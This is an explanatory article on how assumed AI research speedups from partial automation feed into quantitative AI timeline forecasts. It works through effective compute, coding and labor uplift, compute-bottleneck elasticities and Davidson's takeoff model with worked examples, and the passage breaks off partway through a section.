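# How the assumed speedup of AI research from partial automation has moved AI timeline forecasts

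## What is the research speedup multiplier, and why do timeline models include it?

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at a leading AI company. Some forecasters rely on judgment or surveys of experts. Others build quantitative models that project the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms until the two together are enough for that ability. Several of these models include a research speedup multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software research goes with AI help than without it. "Software" here covers the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI, but not the chips. A multiplier of 1 means that AI help makes no difference, while a multiplier of 2 means that a company makes in one year the software progress that would otherwise have taken two.

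The multiplier matters because AI can speed up research well before it can replace researchers. During this period of partial automation, AI does some research tasks and people do the rest. The faster research goes, the sooner the period ends, so a forecaster who assumes a larger speedup gets an earlier date.

### From computing power to a date

*AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, traces the history of forecasting methods back to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg. They estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and expected human-level AI once computers could match it. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra asked instead how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to a brain. She also counted better algorithms as extra computing power. The resulting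 measure, effective compute, is training compute (the computing power used to train a model) multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a company trains with three times as much computing power as before, and new algorithms need half as much computing to reach the same ability, its effective compute has grown sixfold.

To make a forecast, the modeler estimates how much effective compute the milestone needs, projects how fast hardware and algorithms will improve, and finds the date when the projection meets the requirement. In an invented example, the milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, training compute grows fourfold a year, and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year, so the milestone is three years away. If AI help makes software research 1.5 times as fast throughout, algorithmic efficiency grows nearly fourfold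 a year, effective compute grows nearly sixteenfold, and the wait falls to two and a half years. Research that is 50% faster shortens the wait by only a sixth because training compute grows no faster than before. Even this overstates the effect, since algorithmic improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

The requirement is the hard part to estimate. AI Futures Project replaced the comparison with the brain with a measured trend in AI's time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, tracks time horizons for coding tasks. The forecasters guess which time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding and extend the trend until it reaches that level. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead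 (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon that is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one on AI companies' revenue.

Effective compute also has a weakness, because saying that a method reaches the same ability with half the computing requires choosing a measure of ability, and a different measure can give a different figure for the gain.

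### The feedback loop

METR made a simple forecast without a multiplier by extending the time horizon trend in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. AI Futures Project gives several reasons the trend may not stay straight. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, which would slow the trend too. The trend may also steepen by itself, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon. Finally, AI help with research may steepen the trend, and the multiplier represents this effect.

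Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the mechanism into stages. More capable AI supplies more research labor, which increases the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. This loop can start even if no part of it is fully automated. An assistant that only writes and debugs the code for experiments already supplies some labor, and the better model that results can take over a few more tasks.

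Limited experiment compute and the growing difficulty of discovery both weaken the loop. Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, as opposed to training the final model or serving users. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress as trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Researchers supply the ideas and the code, and computers run the tests. If researchers' output doubles while the stock of computers stays the same, many of the new ideas have to wait to be tested. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that faster research also exhausts the easy findings faster, so merely holding a new, higher pace takes more and more labor.

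Modelers need the multiplier to interpret current progress as well as to project future progress. If AI already speeds up research, then some of the recent improvement in AI came from AI's help. In their August 2026 revision, Lifland and colleagues corrected an approximation that had ignored this. Their older code used today's rate of progress as the rate that people would achieve alone. It therefore underestimated how much effective compute had gone into the observed gains in time horizon, and so how much the next gains would require, which would have made the forecast too early.

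### Five numbers for one tool

People who say that AI makes research "twice as fast" may mean different things. The example of Ana, an invented engineer, shows how much these meanings differ. She works in a team of ten at an AI company, and the whole team has just received the same AI coding tool.

The narrowest figure is the time saved on one task. Ana used to need six hours to write a script that launches an experiment and logs the results. With the tool she needs two, a speedup of 3x. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) made a similar measurement. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took the others the full eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Because both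 groups used AI, the pilot doesn't measure the speedup over working without it.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' coding work as a whole. Ana, for example, codes for 20 hours a week. An AI tool triples her speed on half of that work but doesn't help with the other half, which involves an old, badly documented codebase. Her 20 hours of coding now take a little over 13, so her coding uplift is 1.5x. Uplift is harder to measure in practice because engineers change how they work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task. If Ana writes one script while an agent writes another, each script may take as long as before, but she finishes more in the week.

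Ana also spends 20 hours a week reading results, arguing about what they mean and planning the next experiment, and the tool does not help with any of that. Her 40-hour week of work now takes about 33 hours, a speedup of 1.2x. If her nine colleagues divide their time as she does, the team's labor uplift is also 1.2x. Labor uplift is the factor by which AI help multiplies a whole staff's effective research labor, including both coding and other work. The August 2026 forecasters likewise assumed that real coding uplift was higher than the uplift to research labor overall.

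Cotra compares a tenfold labor uplift to putting a researcher inside a time warp, where they live through ten days for each day that passes outside and do everything faster, including thinking and reading. She warns that this is much better than giving each researcher nine new colleagues, since ten people seldom do ten times the useful work of one.

Ana's team has 1.2 times as much labor but the same experiment compute, and its test runs take as long as before. If improvements that used to take the team eleven weeks now take ten, its research speedup multiplier is 1.1x. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the multiplier as the number of weeks without AI help that would yield as much algorithmic progress as one week with it. The baseline excludes AI systems from after 2024, and neither side of the comparison may scale up its computing power significantly. Kokotajlo and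 Lifland expected research to speed up much less than coding even with far more capable AI that made coding about 100 times faster, because teams would still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results.

The research speedup multiplier has different names in different forecasts. *Takeoff Forecast* uses the term "AI R&D progress multiplier". It is part of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI development that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others released in April 2025. The later AI Futures Model uses the term "AI software R&D uplift" for the same quantity.

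All four figures isolate the effect of AI help, whereas the pace of progress is how fast models improve from all causes, including computing power and data, relative to a past period. Suppose Ana's company opens a new data center in the same year, and its models improve 1.4 times as fast as they did the year before. Without the coding tool, they might still have improved 1.3 times as fast. An observer who saw only the 1.4 could easily credit the tool with far too much of the speedup.

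The opposite mistake is to assume that a speedup in overall progress reflects only an equal increase in labor. Better algorithms are only one source of better models, and labor is only one source of better algorithms. Cotra therefore reasons that if AI help alone had doubled the overall pace, algorithmic progress must have more than doubled, and labor must have grown by a still larger factor. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where they call a given acceleration of overall progress a much bigger deal than an equal gain in employees' productivity.

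METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the company's current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more experiment compute, and he attributes a much larger share of the acceleration to that compute than METR does.

### The milestones and the median

A forecast also depends on which milestone it is for. Three milestones are common, and the two easiest to confuse are both versions of "AI can do all the coding".

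The main milestone in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* was the Superhuman Coder (SC). With an SC, a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human coders, each as good as its best human coder and 30 times faster. "Coding" here includes building and running experiments, but not deciding which experiments are worth running.

The Automated Coder (AC) replaced SC as the headline milestone in the AI Futures Model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes AC as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the model, an AC placed in today's company would, on its own, get as much coding done as the human coders would without AI. AC is an easier milestone to reach than SC because it does not require the thirtyfold advantages, so forecasts for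 the two are not directly comparable, even when the same person made both.

An AI could pass either test and still have poor research taste, which is forecasters' term for skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from their results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research and has research taste equal to the best human researcher's. According to Lifland and colleagues, at roughly this point a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. AI 2027 also required a SAR to be 30 times faster and more numerous than people, but the AI Futures Model does not.

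Forecasters usually report a median, the date by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving. To find it, they run the model thousands of times with different plausible inputs and take the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone. The median doesn't measure how widely the runs vary, and it isn't always the forecaster's final opinion. Lifland has moved his own median later than his model's output to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it.

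### Before and after full automation

Before a milestone, the multiplier affects when that milestone arrives. A speedup in 2026 can bring the Automated Coder closer, and a speedup between the Automated Coder and SAR can bring SAR closer, since people still choose the experiments during that period. After SAR, there are no human researchers left to speed up, and the multiplier determines how fast AI improves from there, a phase forecasters call takeoff.

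*Takeoff Forecast* deals almost entirely with the period after the Superhuman Coder arrives. Kokotajlo and Lifland took that arrival as given and estimated how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. Applying the paper's multipliers to the present will give a badly wrong timeline.

The same evidence can change forecasts of when full automation arrives more than forecasts of what follows it. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson's views shifted strongly toward an earlier date for full automation but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating once AI does all the research. Labor had so far sped up research without hitting a shortage of experiment compute, but he thought a shortage could still slow research later.

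### How the forecasts have moved

The multiplier was one of several causes of the forecast changes below. In April 2026, for instance, the main cause was faster measured progress on coding tasks.

- **2023: earlier.** Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, added gradual automation of research to the compute-based method. The research group behind Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* coded his model.
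- **April 2025: earlier.** AI 2027 assumed a speedup that grows on the way to the Superhuman Coder.
- **December 2025: later.** AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model and gave partial automation a weaker effect.
- **April 2026: earlier.** AI Futures Project revised its medians for the Automated Coder.
- **August 2026: slightly earlier.** AI Futures Project began to use coding uplift as its preferred guide to the date.
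- **November 2026: earlier.** Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts for SAR, with METR's assessment as the largest single reason.

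## How does faster coding turn into an earlier forecast date?

Forecasters turn a coding speedup into an earlier date in three steps. They estimate how much extra research labor the faster coding is equivalent to, then how much faster software improves with that labor, and finally how much sooner the milestone arrives as a result. Each step loses some of the gain. With plausible numbers, an eightfold rise in the amount of code researchers write brings a milestone only about a year closer, provided AI help then stays at that level.

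### From coding to labor

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967, gives the speedup of a whole job when only one part of it gets faster. If coding takes up a share f of an engineer's time, and AI makes her coding s times as fast, then

labor uplift = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Ana, the invented engineer from the previous section, codes for half of her week. As fractions of her old week, 1 − f is the time she still spends on everything else, and f/s is the time she now spends coding. A coding uplift of 1.5x gives her an overall speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.33), or 1.2x. An uplift of 3x would give 1.5x, 10x would give 1.8x, and 100x would give just under 2x. No coding tool can take her past 2x, because the 20 hours she spends reading results and planning experiments don't shrink.

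The ceiling depends on how much of the work AI can't help with. If Ana coded for 80% of her week, the ceiling would be 5x. For the same reason, an AI that learns a new kind of task can add more than one that gets faster at an old one. Raising Ana's coding speedup from 10x to 100x would increase her output by less than a tenth, but keeping it at 10x and also speeding up half of her other work tenfold would raise her output from 1.8x to 3.1x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, treats these effects separately, with one parameter for how much more research AI does per unit of computing power as technology improves and another for how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks.

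Amdahl's law assumes that Ana does the same mix of work as before, but she would probably write more code once coding was faster. She might test five variants of an idea instead of two, or run a check she used to skip. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, accounts for this change. He started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and asked how much more research each person was producing.

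His simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economics formula that raises each input to a power reflecting its importance and then multiplies the results. If coding and other work matter equally, research output is the square root of code output times the square root of other output. Producing eight times as much code then multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.8x when coding is eight times as fast.

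The two formulas make different assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and Amdahl's law holds. When σ is 1, the formula is Cobb-Douglas. Below 1 the inputs are complements, so a shortage of either one holds back the other, and above 1 they are substitutes. A constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function covers the whole range. Kwa points out that if σ were 0 and coding took half of researchers' time, their code output could at most double, since every piece of code would need a fixed amount of thinking. An eightfold increase would then be impossible.

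Kwa also found that his estimate barely depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, researchers with a fast coding tool move most of their time to other work, so it would take a coding uplift of about 23x to explain eight times the code. The time they free up raises their research output 2.75-fold. If σ is 2, they spend 83% of their time coding, a coding uplift of 4.8x explains the same code, and research output rises 2.9-fold. Kwa therefore prefers to start from code output rather than coding uplift, because code output reflects how people chose to spend their time as well as how fast they worked.

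All of this assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code, which is doubtful. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote more lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate of that effect is 1.83x. After correcting for it, and assuming that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, he gets a labor uplift between 1.8x and 2.1x. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a visualizer for the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5x, but we can't tell from line counts alone whether the true figure is nearer 2x or 3x.

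The kind of extra labor matters too. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 Redwood Research post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, Ryan Greenblatt names the two kinds that Cotra contrasts. Serial labor acceleration means the same employees work faster, and parallel labor acceleration means the company has more employees. He also considers the parallel kind much less useful.

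Adding researchers speeds up research less than making the same researchers proportionally faster, partly because research often proceeds in a fixed order. If Ana must see the result of each experiment before she can design the next, nine new colleagues can't start the later experiments, but working ten times as fast would get her to them sooner. Large teams also duplicate each other's work. Economists represent this duplication with an exponent, λ, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. If λ were 0.7, a value chosen for illustration, and compute grew in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would make progress only about 5 times as fast (10^0.7).

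Much of the labor AI agents supply is parallel. An engineer who supervises ten agents gets ten streams of work, but she still has to divide up the tasks, give instructions and check the results. Greenblatt therefore warns that an AI that does 90% of the work may be worth far less than a tenfold serial speedup. A company can also overestimate the uplift by asking how long last week's work would have taken without AI, since some of that work was worth doing only because AI reduced the effort involved.

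### From labor to progress

Faster researchers still need computers to test their ideas. Greenblatt combines the two inputs in a simple rule:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

"Software progress" here means the pace at one moment, before diminishing returns set in, and labor is measured as serial speed. The exponents add up to 1 because he assumes that doubling both researchers' speed and their compute would double the pace of progress. The research speedup multiplier holds compute fixed, so it equals the labor uplift raised to the power 0.55. A labor uplift of 4x gives a multiplier of about 2.1x, and a multiplier of 1.7x requires a labor uplift of 1.7^(1/0.55), or about 2.6x. For Ana's team, a labor uplift of 1.2x gives the 1.1x multiplier mentioned earlier.

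The exponents are a guess. Greenblatt considers 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse, and he notes that the choice makes a large difference:

| Labor uplift | Multiplier if labor's exponent is 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.06x | 1.11x | 1.14x |
| 2.6x | 1.3x | 1.7x | 2.0x |
| 4x | 1.5x | 2.1x | 2.6x |
| 10x | 2.0x | 3.5x | 5.0x |

The uncertainty grows when forecasters reason backward from an observed speedup to the labor uplift behind it. Cotra gives labor and compute equal weight, so labor uplift must be the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, and a 2x speedup would require a 4x labor uplift. Greenblatt's preferred exponent would require 3.5x, but his alternative exponents give values from 2.7x to 10x.

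Overall AI progress speeds up less than software progress does. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of overall progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. A labor uplift of 4x, which makes software progress 2.15 times as fast, therefore speeds up overall progress by 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75x. To double the overall pace, software progress would have to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labor uplift of about 5.3x. Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Model to require about 8x. His own alternative exponents imply values from 3.7x to 21x, so two companies where AI has doubled the pace of progress could have very different labor uplifts.

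More experiment compute can speed up progress without any help from AI. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year. Under Greenblatt's rule, this growth raises the research input 1.6-fold a year even if nobody works any faster. If compute grew eightfold over two years while labor uplift reached 3.5x, progress would go about five times as fast, but only a factor of two would come from AI. Tadepalli uses the same rule to split Anthropic's acceleration between compute and AI.

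### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Greenblatt's rule is a Cobb-Douglas function, so it has no ceiling. With enough extra labor, progress can always double again. A CES function with an elasticity below 1 does have one. Tom Davidson works out where it lies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note for the research group Forethought about whether AI could keep improving its own software faster and faster without new hardware. His formula is

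pace = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where K is compute, L is labor, α is the weight on compute, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ. Complements have a ρ below 0. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, which leaves only the compute term. With K fixed at 1, the pace can never exceed α^(1/ρ). If α is one half and ρ is −0.4, that is about 6 times today's pace, however many researchers the company adds and however clever they are. The table shows what the formula gives for equal weights and fixed compute.

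| ρ | σ | Pace with 4x labor | Pace with 100x labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.6x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.8x | 3.9x | 6x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.9x | 6.0x | 32x |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 2.0x | 10x | none |

The four versions of the function give similar results at a labor uplift of 4x, which is within the range people discuss for partial automation, but very different results at 100x. The function's shape therefore matters more for takeoff than for the date of full automation, unless labor and compute are much stronger complements than in any row of the table.

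Researchers at Epoch AI argued for a low ceiling. They borrowed an elasticity of 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated that elasticity in 2014 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson was told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, so the ceiling could be from about 2x to 100x.

Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while full automation could raise labor a thousandfold or more. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods give a higher ρ, probably because firms have time to reorganize production to use whatever is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganize within weeks. He also finds the low ceilings implausible. A ceiling of 2x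 would mean that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could only double the pace of progress, even though they could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize every piece of code. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case a compute shortage would only slightly slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion.

Much depends on which input is scarce. If computing power is scarce, better algorithms ease the shortage because the same chips can run more experiments. A skeptic can answer that progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world's chips can run has fallen over the past ten years, since the largest runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't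 slowed. His reply shows that researchers can make progress with fewer near-frontier experiments, but not how much faster they would have gone with more, because AI companies were also hiring heavily in those years.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies themselves, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they estimated σ from how much the companies increased their compute per employee in response. The increase should be large if a company can easily use compute in place of researchers, and close to zero if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

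The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, was 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes. A second estimate replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages because training runs had grown so much, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At 0, extra labor adds nothing unless the company can also run more experiments. If labor increases 4x while compute stays fixed, and the two have equal weights, the baseline estimate implies a speedup of about 2.3x, while an elasticity of 0 implies none.

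The available data don't settle which estimate is right. No public data series tracks research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of estimated training compute for every company and year, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of compute. A different method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. They also treated all labor as equal in quality, so their estimates don't cover smarter or faster researchers.

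Modelers have therefore had to choose how to treat labor and compute. Davidson's earlier model uses a CES function for software research, according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input, partly to keep the mathematics simple. Under that assumption, the multiplier stays at 1 no matter how fast AI writes code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the computing power needed to run AI researchers may also be scarce. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between running AI researchers and running the experiments they design.

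### From progress to a date

Suppose a milestone is six years of work away at the pace people would manage without AI. A multiplier that stayed at 2 would cut the wait to three years. But the multiplier rises as AI improves, so the forecaster has to divide the work into small slices, divide each slice by the multiplier at that point, and add up the results:

years to the milestone = 6 × ∫ dp / m(p), from p = 0 to p = 1

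Here p is the fraction of the work done so far and m(p) is the multiplier at that point. If m is 1 today and 5 when the milestone arrives, the date still depends on how m rises in between. If m rises exponentially, as 5^p, the integral is (1 − 1/5)/ln 5, or about 0.50, and the wait is 3.0 years. If most of the rise comes late, as in 1 + 4p⁴, the integral is about 0.71 and the wait is 4.3 years.

| Part of the work | Exponential rise: m at the end of the part | Years taken | Late rise: m at the end of the part | Years taken |
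|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Second quarter | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Third quarter | 3.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Last quarter | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 3.0 | | 4.3 |

Most of the time before the forecast date passes while the multiplier is still low, so a large speedup near the end saves little time. Raising the final multiplier from 5 to 10 saves less than eight months on either path, while moving from the exponential path to the late one adds fifteen months. Forecasters therefore need to estimate the middle of the path at least as carefully as the endpoint, although the middle is harder to picture than either today's AI or a fully automated coder. AI 2027's timelines model used an exponential rise, which AI Futures Project later judged too optimistic.

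The starting value also matters, but its effect depends on how the forecaster arrived at the six years. Suppose today's multiplier is 1.5 instead of 1, and still rises exponentially to 5. If the remaining work is six years at the unaided pace, the wait falls from 3.0 years to 2.3. But if the forecaster got six years by extending a recent trend that already included AI's help, the remaining work is nine years at the unaided pace, and the wait rises to 3.5 years. In this case, a higher estimate of today's speedup makes the forecast later, because less of the expected acceleration is still to come.

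A high multiplier can also be evidence that AI has come further than the forecaster thought. On the exponential path, the multiplier reaches 2.2 when half the work is done and eleven months remain. A forecaster who had assumed a multiplier of 1 and three years to go, then measured 2.2, would have reason to move the date two years earlier. On the late path, a multiplier of 2.2 would mean only about six months were left.

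In April 2026, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had a serial labor acceleration of 4x. He wrote that if he learned it did, his median for the Automated Coder would move from about four years away to about 1.3, almost entirely because he would conclude that AI was already closer to the milestone, and very little because he would expect faster progress from the same starting point. This inference depends on the assumed link between the multiplier and the remaining work, which nobody has yet been able to observe all the way to the milestone.

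### Diminishing returns

The calculation so far treats a multiplier of 2 as doubling the pace for as long as the multiplier applies. AI 2027's timelines model inadvertently included the same assumption, which AI Futures Project corrected in December 2025. The assumption is wrong because researchers who work faster reach the harder problems sooner.

The standard correction comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed a model of how ideas accumulate in 1995. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a version of it. In its simplest form,

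growth rate of software = E × S^(−β)

where S is the efficiency of the software, E is the research effort from labor and compute combined, and β is a positive number that sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth that a given effort produces. Effort therefore has to keep rising just to hold the growth rate steady. Suppose that, without AI help, hiring and new chips raise E by 0.5 log units a year, which is about 65%. Software then settles into steady growth of 0.5/β log units a year, at which the rising effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty.

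If AI permanently doubles E, the growth rate doubles at once, then sinks back toward its old rate as the higher S lowers S^(−β). To find the total gain, we can multiply both sides of the equation by S^β. The left side becomes the yearly change in S^β, divided by β, and the right side becomes E. S^β therefore grows in proportion to the total effort researchers have put in so far. Doubled effort follows the same curve as unaided effort, but ahead of it by the time unaided effort takes to double, which is ln 2/0.5, or about 1.4 years. The software's lead therefore settles at about 1.4 years, whatever the value of β.

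The extra speed fades quickly. One year after effort doubles, software is improving 1.4 times as fast as it would have without AI, and it is eight months ahead of where it would have been. After five years, it is improving only 1.04 times as fast and is 1.3 years ahead. If doubling the effort had permanently doubled the pace, software would be five years ahead by then.

In the six-year example, a multiplier that stays at 2 then finishes the work in 4.7 years instead of three. If m(p) is the factor by which AI raises research effort, the exponential path takes 4.0 years instead of 3.0, and the late path takes 4.7 instead of 4.3. The exponential path is delayed more because more of its advantage depended on speedups lasting for years. The shape of the path still matters, but the gap between the two paths narrows from fifteen months to about eight.

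Kwa equates eight times the code with 2.8 times the labor, and Greenblatt's rule converts that into 1.77 times the research effort. If AI help then stayed at that level, and unaided effort grew by 0.5 log units a year, the forecast date would move earlier by a total of ln 1.77/0.5, or about 1.1 years.

But AI help is unlikely to stay at one level. Cotra points out that it would have to keep growing to sustain a faster pace. In the example, E would have to grow by one log unit a year to keep software improving at twice its old rate. With Greenblatt's exponents, if compute and human staff grew no faster than before, labor uplift would have to start at 3.5x, reach nearly 9x after one year and pass 21x after two. The feedback loop from better AI to faster research could provide such increases.

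β determines whether this loop could sustain itself after full automation. Researchers often use r instead, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In this simple model, r equals 1/β. If AI did all the research and compute were no constraint, progress would accelerate whenever r was above 1. If compute stayed fixed and Greenblatt's exponents held, r would have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

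According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, existing estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models put substantial probability on values both above and below 1. The data behind these estimates are weak, because counts of papers miss ideas from other fields, and figures for a single lab's staff and computing power leave out the outside research the lab built on. The post therefore recommends targeted experiments over further analysis of the historical record.

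## How did partial automation shorten the compute-based forecasts that began in 2023?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, usually called the biological anchors report or Bio Anchors, assumed that algorithms and chips would improve at set rates however capable AI became. In 2023 Tom Davidson included AI's speedup of AI research in his Full Takeoff Model, and the central forecast moved from about 2050 to the early 2040s. He estimated that partial automation brought the date about six years closer.

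Davidson's milestone is much broader than automated coding. It is the year when AI could do all the cognitive work in the economy, including the mental part of manual jobs, such as a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak. "Could" means that switching to AI would be profitable, that organizations could switch within a year, and that enough computing power would exist to run all the copies needed. Dates for this milestone aren't directly comparable with those for the Superhuman Coder or the Automated Coder.

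### What Davidson kept from Bio Anchors

Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes Cotra's training requirement as a wide probability distribution over the amount of computing needed with 2020 algorithms. He adopted this requirement but multiplied it by ten because his milestone is harder than hers. His median is 10^36 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. That is about 300 billion times the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used in the largest training run at the time.

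He then replaced the fixed rates of improvement with growth equations in which algorithms and chips improve faster when more research goes into them, and both people and AI can do the research.

### How AI's share of the work speeds up research

Davidson needed to estimate how much AI could do at each stage before it could do everything. He guessed that training an AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a ten-thousandth of what an AI able to do all of them would require. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. The distance between the two training requirements is the "effective FLOP gap". He interpolated between them, so that AI can do a few more tasks with each increase in effective compute.

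The evidence for a gap of 10,000 is thin. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson reasons partly from OpenAI's language models. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing as training GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it roughly 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest 100 or less. He considers gaps as small as 10 and as large as 100 million plausible.

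The next step converts the share of tasks that AI does into extra research. If AI took over half the tasks of Ana's ten-person team, all ten people could work on the other half, and each remaining task would get twice as much human attention. That alone doubles the team's output, provided AI does its half at least as well as they did. AI can also do far more of its own tasks than people ever did, which helps further if extra work on some tasks partly makes up for a shortage on others. For a share x of tasks, the limits are

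minimum speedup = 1 / (1 − x)

maximum speedup = 1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another, as in the CES function above. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the exponent in the second formula 3.

| Share of tasks AI does | Minimum speedup | Maximum with unlimited AI labor |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.95x |
| 40% | 1.7x | 4.6x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x |
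| 75% | 4x | 64x |

If AI does half of a team's work, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to at most 2x, while Davidson's model treats 2x as the minimum. The difference comes entirely from ρ, which sets how easily tasks can substitute for each other. If they can't substitute at all, the maximum speedup in his model also falls to 2x. Davidson based his value for ρ on economic evidence that he calls only weakly relevant.

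The table covers only labor. Davidson also reserved a fixed share of research tasks for equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. In software research, this equipment is the compute used to run experiments.

Davidson's guesses for the speedup of AI research are modest. He expects AI research to be easier to automate than most other work. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, he thinks it will have sped up AI research about 1.3x if it also does 20% of research tasks, and about 1.8x if it does 40%. He gives a 15% chance that the speedup is below 1.3x and a 30% chance that it is above 1.8x.

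### From research to effective compute

AI's contribution multiplies whatever people contribute. If hiring doubles the research input and AI doubles it again, the total is four times as large.

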